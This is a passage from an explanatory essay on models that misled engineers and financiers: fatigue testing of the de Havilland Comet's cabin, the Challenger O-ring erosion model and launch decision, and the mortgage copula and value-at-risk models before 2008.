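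The company then relied on tests to show the margin. British rules required a cabin designed to hold twice the working pressure (2P) and proof tested to 1⅓P. De Havilland designed for 2½P and tested to 2P. Its engineers believed that a cabin undamaged by 2P would never fail in fatigue at P, and the Air Registration Board agreed. Airliner designers of the 1930s had concentrated on static strength and given little or no thought to fatigue (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2015). By 1951 unexpected failures in turbulence had persuaded the industry to test wings under repeated loads, but a cabin goes through only one large load cycle per flight, and few engineers thought it at risk.

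The figure of 28,000 psi was an average over two or three inches of skin. Tension cannot cross a hole, so the metal beside the hole carries more of it, an effect called stress concentration. For a round hole in a wide sheet pulled from both ends, the textbook solution gives a stress at the sides of the hole three times the stress far from it. One radius further out, the stress is only 1.2 times the far stress. The average over that strip is 1.7 times the far stress, which does not show how high the peak is. The corners of the Comet's windows had a radius of three inches, so de Havilland was averaging over about the distance in which a peak fades.

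A static test to 2P does not reveal the peak stress either, because aluminium alloy is ductile. When the most heavily loaded spot reaches its yield stress, it stretches a little and the metal next to it takes up the extra load, so the sheet holds. Fatigue depends much more on the local peak, because a crack can start in a very small area and then spread through metal that was never highly stressed.

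### The test in the water tank

After the Naples accident, the RAE took Yoke Uncle, a Comet that had made about 1,230 pressurised flights, and filled and surrounded its cabin with water. If the cabin had been pressurised with air, a failure would have been as violent as a 500 lb bomb. Water hardly compresses, so a failure releases little energy and leaves the evidence in place, and the water outside the cabin supports the weight of the water inside. Pumps repeatedly raised the cabin to working pressure and released it while rams bent the wings to imitate gusts. About every thousand cycles, the engineers raised the pressure to 1⅓ times working pressure, as in a proof test.

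The cabin burst after 3,057 cycles, including its real flights, though its hoped-for life was 10,000. The failure started near the edge of the skin, at a corner of the forward escape hatch on the left side. Algae from the water had stained part of the broken surface, which showed that the crack had been open for several cycles before the cabin burst. The burst happened during one of the checks at higher pressure, but the inquiry thought that a few more ordinary cycles would also have caused it.

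De Havilland repaired the cabin, and the RAE fixed strain gauges near the window corners. From the readings, the RAE estimated a peak stress of about 43,000 psi at the edge of the skin at working pressure. De Havilland objected that this implied 86,000 psi at twice working pressure (2P), well above the alloy's breaking stress, yet its test cabin had not burst. Cohen's technical assessors answered that the metal would have yielded locally and passed load to the metal around it. They accepted both stress figures, one as an average and the other as a peak.

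Wreckage linked the Elba accident to the tank test. Paint from the cabin wall on the wings showed that the cabin had burst while the wings were still attached. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up the piece of roof where the break began, which held two windows for radio aerials. Cohen thought the crack had probably started at a corner of the rear window, at the edge of a bolt hole with signs of fatigue. The opposite corner of the same window had a small crack from manufacture. Workers had drilled out its ends to stop it spreading, and no witness found fatigue there. Almost nothing was recovered from the deep water off Naples, and the inquiry concluded only that the same cause was at least possible for that accident.

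Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not entirely satisfied with the fatigue explanation because, if Yoke Uncle's life was typical, two other cabins were unlikely to have failed after only about a third as many flights. Percy Walker, head of structures at the RAE, testified that the lives of nominally identical structures under high stress vary by a factor of at least nine. The lives of the three cabins differed by a factor of little more than three. Tye agreed that fatigue became the most probable cause once the investigators had eliminated every other. An engineer named Jablonsky blamed the glue that joined the skin to its stiffeners, but Yoke Uncle's glue was sound after 3,521 hours of flying, and Cohen rejected this explanation.

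### Why the 1953 test misled

The test section was the front 26 feet of a cabin. De Havilland first used it to prove static strength, loading it twice to double the working pressure P, a number of times to between P and 2P, and about 2,000 times to slightly above P. In the summer of 1953, as regulators began to draft fatigue rules for cabins, the company pressurized the same section to P about 16,000 more times, until it failed from a fatigue crack at a window corner.

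| Cabin | Highest recorded pressure | Cycles | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test section | 2P | about 18,000 | fatigue crack at a window corner |
| Yoke Uncle | 1⅓P | 3,057 | burst in the tank from a hatch corner |
| Yoke Peter | 1⅓P | 1,290 | broke up near Elba |
| Yoke Yoke | 1⅓P | 900 | broke up near Naples, cause unproven |

The overload permanently stretched the metal at the window corner. Suppose, for illustration, that the alloy behaves like a spring up to 45,000 psi, roughly its specified yield strength, and then stretches without carrying more stress. At 2P the corner would reach 86,000 psi if it still behaved like a spring, but its stress stops at 45,000 and the metal stretches permanently. When the pressure drops, the surrounding skin springs back and squeezes the stretched metal, leaving a compression of 86,000 − 45,000 = 41,000 psi. The next flight adds 43,000 psi of tension,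 so the corner peaks at only 2,000 psi. The same calculation for an aircraft proof-tested to 1⅓P gives a compression of 12,000 psi and a peak of about 31,000. In a cabin that had never been above P, the corner would reach the full 43,000.

Real metal hardens as it stretches, so the true contrast was smaller. But fatigue cracks grow mainly while tension holds them open, and in the test section the corners were in compression for most of each cycle.

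Sir Arnold Hall, the RAE's director, suggested this explanation at the inquiry, and Cohen accepted it as a partial explanation that nobody could prove directly. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, goes further and attributes the section's long life largely to the overload.

The test section also lacked the full set of windows, and the engineers had closed its open end with a stiff bulkhead near the critical windows. The assessors could not tell whether the bulkhead made the structure stronger or weaker. The company cycled the section only to about P, whereas the draft civil rule of June 1953 called for 15,000 cycles at 1¼P to allow for variation between cabins. Natural variation alone probably does not explain the result, since the section lasted 14 times as long as Yoke Peter, well beyond the factor of nine that Walker cited as the least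 to expect.

R. H. T. Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, said he had known that an overload might lengthen the section's life. He judged that 18,000 cycles was a large enough margin to allow for this, since no Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights. Cohen found this reasonable given what was known at the time. However, Harper's reasoning holds only if the overload lengthens the life modestly, and a test on an overloaded section could not show whether it did.

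The Comet therefore differs from the steel rods and the Tacoma bridge, whose tests avoided the conditions in which the missing mechanism acts. De Havilland's test applied the right pressure for more cycles than any Comet would fly, and the specimen even failed in the same way and at the same kind of place as the aircraft in service. But an earlier strength test on that specimen had suppressed fatigue at the points where it was strongest in service.

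### Later work on the stresses and the cracks

The RAE went on testing retired Comets. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, repeatedly pressurised the cabin of one, Yoke Roger, to working pressure, repairing cracks as they went. By 11,319 cycles, sixteen window and hatch corners had cracked. They estimated that stress was highest at the edge of the openings, at up to 47,700 psi, yet every crack started at a rivet hole a short distance from the edge. Stress at the outer row of rivets was only about 20,000 psi, but they estimated that a sharp-edged hole might triple it locally. These rivets held the frames that reinforced the openings, so the reinforcement itself had introduced stress concentrations.

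Their cabin also lasted longer than Yoke Uncle, with the first failure coming after about twice as many cycles and cracks growing about a quarter as fast. This time the tank had applied only pressure, with no wing loads. The inquiry had thought gusts added little to the stress in the cabin, but Atkinson and colleagues concluded that loads other than pressure shorten its life appreciably, and that simplified tests are likely to overstate the life in service. With only two cabins, each with its own history, they could not reliably separate this effect from ordinary variation. They also found that a crack a quarter of an inch long, about the smallest they usually saw, had already used up some 90 per cent of its life, so routine inspection would have given little warning.

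Withey (2019), in *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, reworked the RAE's measurements with a law of crack growth that Paris and Erdogan proposed in 1963:

da/dN = A(ΔK)^m, with ΔK = Δσ√(πa)

Here a is the length of the crack, N the number of cycles, Δσ the swing in stress during each cycle, and A and m constants of the material. Withey, a metallurgist at the University of Birmingham, found m to be about 5, so doubling the stress makes a crack of a given length grow 32 times as fast. At the RAE's peak stress of 43,000 psi, the crack would grow about 8.5 times as fast as at de Havilland's average of 28,000 psi.

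Withey examined a replica of Yoke Peter's fracture surface and found a probable starter crack about 1.5 mm long in the bevelled edge of the bolt hole, where the bolt head would have hidden it. He calculated a life of 1,272 cycles, against 1,290 actual flights. The close match is partly luck, because with the exponent m at 5, a 5 per cent error in the stress shifts the predicted life by more than 20 per cent. Still, the calculation shows that a small manufacturing flaw and the measured stresses are enough to account for the loss. Cohen had blamed the high stress around the openings and treated local flaws as unavoidable triggers, whereas Withey gives the flaw a larger role.

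The Comet's windows had tightly rounded corners, not the square ones that popular accounts blame, and Yoke Peter's crack began at an aerial window in the roof. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows a later Comet with rounder windows whose skin still cracked at rivet holes under repeated pressurisation.

De Havilland promised the inquiry thicker skin and redesigned openings, and the Comet returned to airline service in 1958. The Air Registration Board decided to ask for at least two airframes of each new type, one for static tests and one for fatigue tests. In July 1956 the British requirements explicitly called for the fatigue test to use a complete pressure cabin that had not been through strength tests.

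## Cold O-rings in the space shuttle Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, where a pair of rubber O-rings should have kept it in. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had a model that set an upper limit on how deeply the gas could burn into a ring. The limit held only if the ring had already sealed the joint, and cold rubber seals slowly. The model left out this effect, although Thiokol's engineers had measured it in bench tests the year before.

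### How the joint worked

Each booster was a steel tube made of four segments that crews stacked at the launch site. Three "field joints" connected the segments, so each flight's two boosters had six in total. At each joint, the rim of the upper segment (the tang) fit into a U-shaped channel (the clevis) on the segment below. Two O-rings, loops of rubber 0.280 inches thick, sat one behind the other in grooves in the clevis and pressed against the tang. Putty filled the space between the rings and the burning propellant.

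*The Cause of the Accident* (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986) explains how the joint should have sealed. At ignition, hot gas pushes the putty forward like a piston, compressing the air ahead of it. The air forces the primary O-ring into the thin gap between the tang and clevis. If gas gets past that ring, the secondary ring should seal in the same way.

Thiokol's original analysis predicted that pressure inside the booster would close the gap in the joint. In 1977, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the metal parts bent away from each other instead, an effect engineers call joint rotation. This widened the gap at the primary ring by as much as 0.052 inches. For the joint that failed on Challenger, the Commission calculated a widening of 0.029 inches at the primary ring and 0.017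 inches at the secondary. The gap starts to widen at ignition, widens fastest 0.2 to 0.3 seconds later and stops widening after about 0.6 seconds.

The gas therefore has to push the ring into place within the first 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, before the gap has opened far. Otherwise the rubber, squeezed since assembly, must spring back fast enough to stay in contact as the metal moves away. Cold makes both harder. In the failed joint, the average gap before ignition was probably 0.004 inches, so tight that the ring pressed against all three walls of its groove and the gas could not get behind it. A warm ring becomes round again as the gap opens, which lets the gas in behind it, but a cold ring stays flat.

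### The erosion model and the "safety factor of three"

Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History*. Thiokol blamed holes in the putty, which focused the gas into a jet that struck one point on the ring. Its engineers calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed, so from 1984 NASA approved flights on a margin of about 5 per cent.

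The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, took the model apart. Its first part calculated the heat reaching the rubber from reasonable physical laws. The second part converted heat into depth with a power law fitted to data on a similar material:

erosion depth ∝ heat^0.58

The modellers then adjusted other constants until the results matched the observed erosion. Erosion depth in the model rises slowly with heat because the exponent is low. For example, doubling the heat adds about 50 per cent to the depth, and tripling the depth takes 6.6 times the heat. But some of the data points behind the formula lay at twice the fitted value and others at half of it. From that scatter alone, a ring with a predicted loss of 0.090 inches could lose 0.180 inches, which is more than its radius of 0.140 inches. The strength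 of the jet also depended on holes in the putty that nobody could predict. Feynman was most troubled that people believed the model's results.

Feynman also criticized the claimed safety margin. After flight 51-C in January 1985, officials noted that hot gas had burned through a third of an O-ring's radius, and that in an experiment a ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its design has failed. The O-ring design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint. The ratio of the failure depth to the last observed depth is a useful margin only if the next flight resembles the last.

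In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a flight two months earlier. The joint had the same kind of double seal as the one that failed on Challenger. Its primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum of 0.090 inches, and had never sealed. The secondary ring had eroded by 0.032 inches but held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, told the Commission that this was the maximum "if the primary O-ring seals". When it does not, gas keeps flowing past and burns away much more rubber.

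Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that this result also made the analysis of the field joints suspect. He blamed the leak check, in which crews pumped air between the two rings after assembly. At 100 pounds per square inch (psi), the putty could hide a primary ring that did not seal, but a check at 200 psi, which the field joints already had, would expose it. This was a plausible explanation for one bad ring, but a ring can pass a leak check on the launch pad and still fail to move in time at ignition, which the model could not represent.

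The higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty. The share of flights with damaged nozzle O-rings rose from 12 per cent with a 50 psi leak check to 56 per cent at 100 psi and 88 per cent at 200 psi.

### Slow rubber

Flight 51-C took off with its joints at an estimated 53 °F, the coldest launch until then. Gas passed the primary O-rings in two field joints and blackened the grease behind them. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the parts, described a race between the erosion of a ring and its sealing. The erosion model dealt with a gas jet striking a ring already in place. It had no term for the time a ring takes to seat, or for how that time changes with temperature.

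Thiokol then measured how quickly the rubber recovers. Its engineers squeezed O-rings between metal plates and pulled the plates apart about as far and as fast as the joint opens.

| Temperature | Time the ring lost contact with the metal |
|---|---|
| 100 °F | none |
| 75 °F | 2.4 seconds |
| 50 °F | still no contact after 10 minutes, when the test ended |

A joint finishes opening in 0.6 seconds, and even at 75 °F the rubber could not spring back that fast on its own. Most joints at that temperature still sealed because gas pressure pushed the rings into place. The bench test did not include the gas, so engineers could not use it to predict whether a given joint would leak. It did show that a cold joint could seal only if the gas arrived in time.

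In August 1985 Thiokol sent the results to Marshall. It estimated that the secondary ring would seal in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, would be less likely to seal between 0.17 and 0.33 seconds, and would have only a slight chance of sealing after that. A presentation in September again covered how well the secondary ring springs back, but did not mention temperature.

After the accident, the Commission had access to test rigs that combined rising pressure, an opening gap and cold. With a starting gap of 0.004 inches, O-rings did not seal at 25 °F, were marginal at 40 to 50 °F, and sealed consistently without leaking only at 55 °F and above. With a looser gap of 0.020 inches, most sealed even at 25 °F. Separate measurements showed that a compressed ring springs back five times as fast at 75 °F as at 30 °F.

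On the morning of the launch the air was 36 °F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. The Commission estimated the coldest point of the failed joint at 28 ± 5 °F, while the sunlit side of the same booster was about 50 °F. Between 0.7 and 2.5 seconds after ignition, the joint released about three puffs of smoke a second, which matches the rate at which the boosters flex at lift-off. A flame appeared there after 58 seconds.

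The Commission blamed a joint design that was too sensitive to several factors together, including cold. Earlier use had stretched the segments, which helped to make the gap so tight. Putty could delay the gas by half a second or more, rainwater may have frozen in the joint, and a nearby strut widened the gap further. Other joints on Challenger were about as cold and as tight but did not visibly leak. The Commission also warned that the small rigs did not reproduce everything in a real joint.

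### The argument on the night before

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26 °F at the planned launch time. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs that evening's telephone conference between Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the launch site in Florida. Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rings, thicken their grease and delay sealing past the first 0.17 seconds, the period in which he trusted the secondary ring. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53 °F, the lowest temperature in the company's flight experience.

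Lund was asking NASA to stay within the domain of validity, in the sense used for the steel rods. Marshall's managers objected to the temperature limit he proposed. Mulloy said that no launch rule mentioned joint temperature, that 24 flights had succeeded without one, and that the new limit might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Someone pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had shown leakage past the rings at 75 °F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the 53 °F flight was blacker and covered more of the ring, but he could not quantify his concern when asked.

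Marshall could also cite cold tests. In two laboratory trials at 30 °F, full-size rings had sealed under pressure that rose as it does in the motor, and motors fired on the ground at 40 to 49 °F had shown no ring damage. But the laboratory rig was not a real joint, and the ground motors lay on their sides. Technicians had also reworked the putty in those motors before firing, apparently to remove the holes that let jets through. This preparation suppressed damage that the tests might have revealed, as had happened with the Comet's test section.

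Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued separately that nobody had qualified the motor below 40 °F. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55 °F that night. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would barely cool in several hours at 100 below zero. The limit was based on a temperature that hardly changed overnight, while the O-rings sat close to the outside of the steel case.

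Thiokol asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against a launch. According to Boisjoly, Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then said the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. Lund told the Commission that his company had always had to prove it was ready to fly, but that night it was trying to prove that the motor would not work. The NASA officials who made the final launch decision did not hear about the dispute.

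Holloway, in *From Bridges and Rockets, Lessons for Software Systems*, compares the Thiokol engineers with Condron, who doubted the Tacoma deck but could not show what was wrong with it. Holloway concludes that managers should take engineers' doubts seriously even when the engineers cannot fully support them. That is sound advice when a delay would do little harm. Waiting for a warmer day would have answered Boisjoly's objection, but Mulloy feared that a permanent 53-degree limit would stop winter launches.

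### What the flight record could show

The Commission faulted the managers for comparing only the flights with damaged rings. Seven flights had damage in a field joint, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 °F. Those temperatures alone show no obvious trend, but all the undamaged flights took place at 66 °F or warmer. All four flights below 65 °F had damage, compared with three of the nineteen warmer ones. (The Commission counts twenty warmer flights, but the boosters from one sank before anyone could inspect them.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

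Cold flights had O-ring damage more often than warm ones even when the leak-check pressure was the same. The pressure is a rival explanation because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised it to 200 psi in the field joints, while most of the earlier flights, in warmer weather, had used 50 psi. Among the fifteen flights checked at 200 psi, all four cold ones had damage, but only two of the eleven warm ones did. A split that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 91 tries. Anyone at the conference could have calculated this from the flight records.

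In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published a fuller analysis. They fitted a logistic model to the 23 flights with recovered boosters. In such a model, the odds that a given joint suffers damage change by a constant factor for each degree:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a − b × t

where p is the probability of damage and t is the joint temperature. An illustrative refit to the damage records and temperatures in the Commission's tables, treating all six joints on a flight as independent, gives a = 4.99 and b = 0.1143. Each ten degrees of cooling then roughly triples the odds of damage. The fitted probability for one joint is 13 per cent at 60 °F and 81 per cent at 31 °F, the temperature that the Commission's table of flights gives for Challenger.

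A damaged ring does not always destroy a shuttle, so Dalal and his co-authors added estimates for the later steps, in which gas passes the primary ring and the secondary ring also fails. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at no less than 13 per cent at 31 °F, and at about 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60 °F.

Michael Lavine objected in 1991 that 31 °F lies far outside the data. The coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer, and the launch temperatures of all 23 flights span only 28 degrees. A cruder rule, with one constant probability of damage above 65 °F and another below it, illustrates his point.

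| Joint temperature | Logistic curve | Two-level rule |
|---|---|---|
| 75 °F | 3% | 4% |
| 60 °F | 13% | 21% |
| 53 °F | 26% | 21% |
| 31 °F | 81% | 21% |

The two-level rule fits the 23 flights slightly better than the logistic curve, but it has an advantage because its cut-off was chosen after seeing the data. Their predictions at 31 °F differ by a factor of four, and the flight record cannot show which is right. The logistic curve's 95 per cent interval at 31 °F is wide, from 15 to 99 per cent, but it covers only parameter uncertainty and assumes that the curve keeps its shape in the cold.

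In 2008 Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz proposed a Bayesian model instead. Engineers state how likely they think damage is and how strongly they think cold affects it, and the flight data then update those judgements. The model gives a probability of damage for each assumed strength of the temperature effect. Unlike the logistic formula, it makes the assumption about cold explicit, but its estimates at 31 °F depend largely on the engineers' judgement.

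Even the cautious two-level rule gives about a 75 per cent chance of damage in at least one of the six joints on a cold flight. The flight record was therefore enough to show that cold launches damaged rings and that another one probably would. It could not show whether the damage would stop short of a leak, because none of the 138 field joints inspected had burned through. Predicting that required knowledge of the mechanism, part of which the 1985 bench tests had already supplied. In those tests, the rubber did not recover within ten minutes at 50 °F, so there was a physical reason to expect a ring to perform worse at 30 °F. This makes it hard to defend a rule that assigns the same risk to every temperature below 65 °F. Only a test combining cold rings, rising pressure and an opening gap could have shown how much worse a ring would perform, and the first rigs to do this properly were built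 after the accident.

### How the damage became acceptable

Some engineers had objected to the joint from the start. In 1977, after the water test showed the gap opening, Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". A 1979 memo that he wrote for his superior's signature used the same word for Thiokol's defence of the design. In December 1982 NASA formally stopped counting the secondary ring as a backup. Yet the Commission found that managers at NASA and Thiokol kept treating it as one, and that later flight reviews cited the backup as a reason to accept erosion.

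Managers widened the range of damage they would accept each time a new kind appeared. NASA did not mention the 1981 erosion in the review for the next flight. By 1984 its reviewers accepted "some" erosion, and after 51-C Thiokol called leakage past a primary ring "not desirable but acceptable". An 18-page briefing on that flight mentioned low temperature, but the one-page version for NASA's top review did not. When the nozzle ring failed outright in 1985, Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's last. Five days before that launch, a clerk wrongly marked the problem as closed in the tracking system. Feynman compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, because they took each safe flight as evidence that the next would be safe.

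The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of this history in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, calling it the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved followed their organisation's procedures for judging risk and did not knowingly gamble with lives. Each decision built on the last, and a result that would have alarmed an outsider came to look ordinary. Boisjoly's testimony to the Commission fits this account. He said he had been comfortable flying with the joint "under normal circumstances", meaning conditions like those of earlier flights.

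Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan attributes to culture what is better explained by power. In his view, managers under pressure to launch overruled engineers who knew better. The evidence from the evening before the launch supports him. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching, and the managers reversed the recommendation not to launch anyway. His explanation fits the preceding years less well, when Thiokol's engineers often defended the joint against their counterparts at Marshall. In 1984, Marshall pressed for design changes that Thiokol's engineers did not consider mandatory.

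## Mortgage and trading risk models before the 2008 crisis

In 2006 the rating agency Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Rating agencies judged such securities with models that had few parameters, and banks used other small models to limit their traders' daily losses. The models fit the available records fairly well, but most of those records came from years when American house prices were rising.

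### Pooling and tranching

A bank that makes home loans can sell them to an issuer, which pools thousands of loans and sells investors notes that pay out from the borrowers' repayments. These notes, called tranches, take losses in order. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it have lost everything.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) shows how the risk of pooled notes depends on whether the bonds default independently. In its example, two bonds each have a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. An issuer pools them and sells two notes. The junior note fails if either bond defaults, and the senior note fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior note has a 1 per cent chance of failing. With a third bond and a third note, the senior note has a 0.1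 per cent chance of failing and the middle note 2.8 per cent, so two-thirds of the money is in notes safer than any bond in the pool. But if the bonds always default together, the senior note is as risky as a single bond.

Issuers also gathered the riskier tranches of many pools into a new pool and sliced that into tranches. A security backed by a pool of loans or bonds is a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and one backed by tranches of other CDOs is a CDO-squared. Other structured securities backed 2.6 per cent of CDOs by value in 1998 and 55 per cent by 2006. About 60 per cent of structured securities had an AAA rating, compared with less than 1 per cent of corporate bonds.

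### The one-factor Gaussian copula

The rating of a senior note depends on how often loans default together. Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, developed the standard model of this between 1987 and 1991 for a firm that hoped to help banks swap loans. According to MacKenzie and Spears (2014) in "The Formula That Killed Wall Street", he had almost no direct data on how companies' fortunes move together, so he borrowed the usual model of share prices and the most familiar form of correlation.

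In the model, each borrower i has a hidden score

Xᵢ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ

where Z is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and εᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation ρ sets how much the shared part matters. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold, which the modeller chooses so that each borrower defaults with probability p.

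In a very large pool, individual luck averages out, and the share of loans that default depends only on Z:

D(Z) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ Z) / √(1 − ρ)]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a bell-curve variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The worse the economy, the larger the share. The chance that more than a share x of the loans default is therefore

P(D > x) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ]

Vasicek's model covered only whether loans default within one period. Around 1999, David Li, a statistician working for Canadian banks, extended it to cover when they default. Li borrowed copula functions, which combine separate probability distributions into a joint one, from actuaries who had used them to model how one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying. All three main rating agencies used versions of the Gaussian (bell-curve) copula in the software they offered for CDOs.

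Suppose, for illustration, that a senior note loses money once 40 per cent of the loans in a large pool default. This would be the case if lenders recover half of each bad loan and the junior notes absorb losses up to 20 per cent of the pool. With a default probability of 5 per cent and a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives

Φ[(−1.645 + 0.949 × 0.253) / 0.316] = Φ(−4.44)

or about 4 in a million. If a national fall in house prices lifts the default probability to 20 per cent, the same formula gives about 3 in 100, more than 6,000 times as much. The table, also illustrative arithmetic, shows how the chance of a loss changes with both parameters.

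| Default probability | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0004% | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 12.5% |

The model allows for bad years, because Z can be low. With p at 5 per cent and ρ at 0.1, it gives a chance of about 1 in 270 that at least a fifth of the loans default. The formula contains no information about houses, so the modeller has to judge whether that chance is realistic.

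### What supported the copula

Rating agencies had long records of how often corporate bonds default, and Fitch used such a record to set the default probabilities in its CDO model. But large-scale lending to subprime borrowers, people with weak credit records, was too new to have much history. Correlations between defaults were even harder to measure. In the late 1990s modellers commonly used the correlation between companies' share prices instead, without any theoretical justification.

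Investment banks later ran the copula backwards, starting from the market price of a CDO tranche and solving for the correlation that would produce it. If the model were right, every tranche of the same CDO would give the same correlation, because all of them depend on the same pool. In practice, the senior tranches needed a higher correlation than the middle ones, a pattern traders called the correlation skew.

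The skew is the kind of patterned error that points to a wrong model structure, as in O'Hagan's example of a machine modelled without friction. Banks responded by letting the correlation vary from tranche to tranche, which made the model match market prices exactly. A fit obtained this way is no evidence for the model. One quant (a mathematical modeller in finance) described the result to MacKenzie and Spears before the crisis as "an elaborate interpolation".

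### Value at risk and its backtests

Banks measured the risk of their trading positions with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a small, stated share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99 per cent level is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. When daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, the 99 per cent VaR is 2.33 times their standard deviation. Many banks instead applied each day's market moves from the past year or longer to their current portfolio, sorted the results and took the loss at the 1 per cent mark.

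A backtest counts the days on which the actual loss exceeded the VaR, which supervisors call exceptions. In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed rules that used a year of 250 trading days. A correct 99 per cent model has 2.5 exceptions a year on average. Banks with five or more could be required to hold more capital, and supervisors presumed that a model with ten or more was faulty. A correct model would have ten or more in about one year out of 4,000.

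Before the crisis, most tests of banks' value-at-risk (VaR) models gave good results. A 2002 study by Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien found that the VaR figures of six large American banks between 1998 and early 2000 were conservative on average, though some losses far exceeded them and exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR) tended to cluster. O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń later found that large banks' VaR was highly conservative before the crisis but that exceptions were excessive and clustered during it. The Swiss bank UBS reported 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008.

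Larger market moves alone can produce numbers like these. For example, if a bank estimates its VaR in a calm period and does not update it, it should expect about 31 exceptions a year after the standard deviation of its daily results doubles, and about 55 if it triples. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said his firm was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, one such day has a probability of about 3 in 10¹³⁸, so the standard deviation he was using no longer described the market.

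UBS's largest losses came from positions that added almost nothing to its value at risk. The bank held senior tranches of mortgage CDOs and had insured many of them against the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses. Past price movements suggested that this covered any likely loss, so the bank's risk systems treated the positions as fully hedged. Backtests could not reveal the problem until the tranches' prices fell.

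### A nationwide fall in house prices

American house prices had fallen in single regions, such as Texas in the 1980s, but rating models gave little or no weight to a large fall across the whole country. In March 2007 an investment firm asked Fitch about its subprime model on a call. According to the firm's account, which Coval and colleagues reproduce, Fitch said the model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a low or middle single-digit percentage each year, as they had for 50 years. Fitch said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and would break down completely if they fell by 1 or 2 per cent a year. Losses might then reach notes rated AA or AAA.

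The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's subprime model ran each mortgage pool through 1,250 simulated economic scenarios, in which house prices rose by about 4 per cent a year on average. It found that the model put little weight on a sharp national fall in prices. Moody's had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities before it introduced a model specifically for them in late 2006.

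Coval and colleagues used a simulation to test how much such assumptions matter. They built 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 per cent chance of default over five years and a correlation of 0.20 within each pool. The notes that absorbed losses between 6 and 12 per cent of a pool earned the lowest investment-grade rating. The researchers then pooled those notes and sliced them again, and the middle slice of the new pool earned AAA. When they raised the bonds' default probability to 7.5 per cent, that slice's rating dropped to the BBB range. At 10 per cent, it fell below the lowest rating on the scale and the slice lost half of its expected payment. The senior notes of the original pools lost only about 0.01 per cent of their expected payment at the same default probability.

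The AAA rating in the second round also depends on the assumption that defaults in different pools are independent. A national fall in house prices raises defaults in every pool at once, so the simulation probably understates how badly CDO-squareds built on mortgages performed.

Coval and colleagues attribute the problem largely to uncertain parameters and recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for this uncertainty. That would have made ratings more cautious, but an analyst who updated on records that contained no national price fall would still have given such a fall too little weight. The copula can represent the outcome, as the 20 per cent row of the table shows. The structural error was in the previous step, when the agencies estimated the default probability.

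### Looser lending behind the same credit scores

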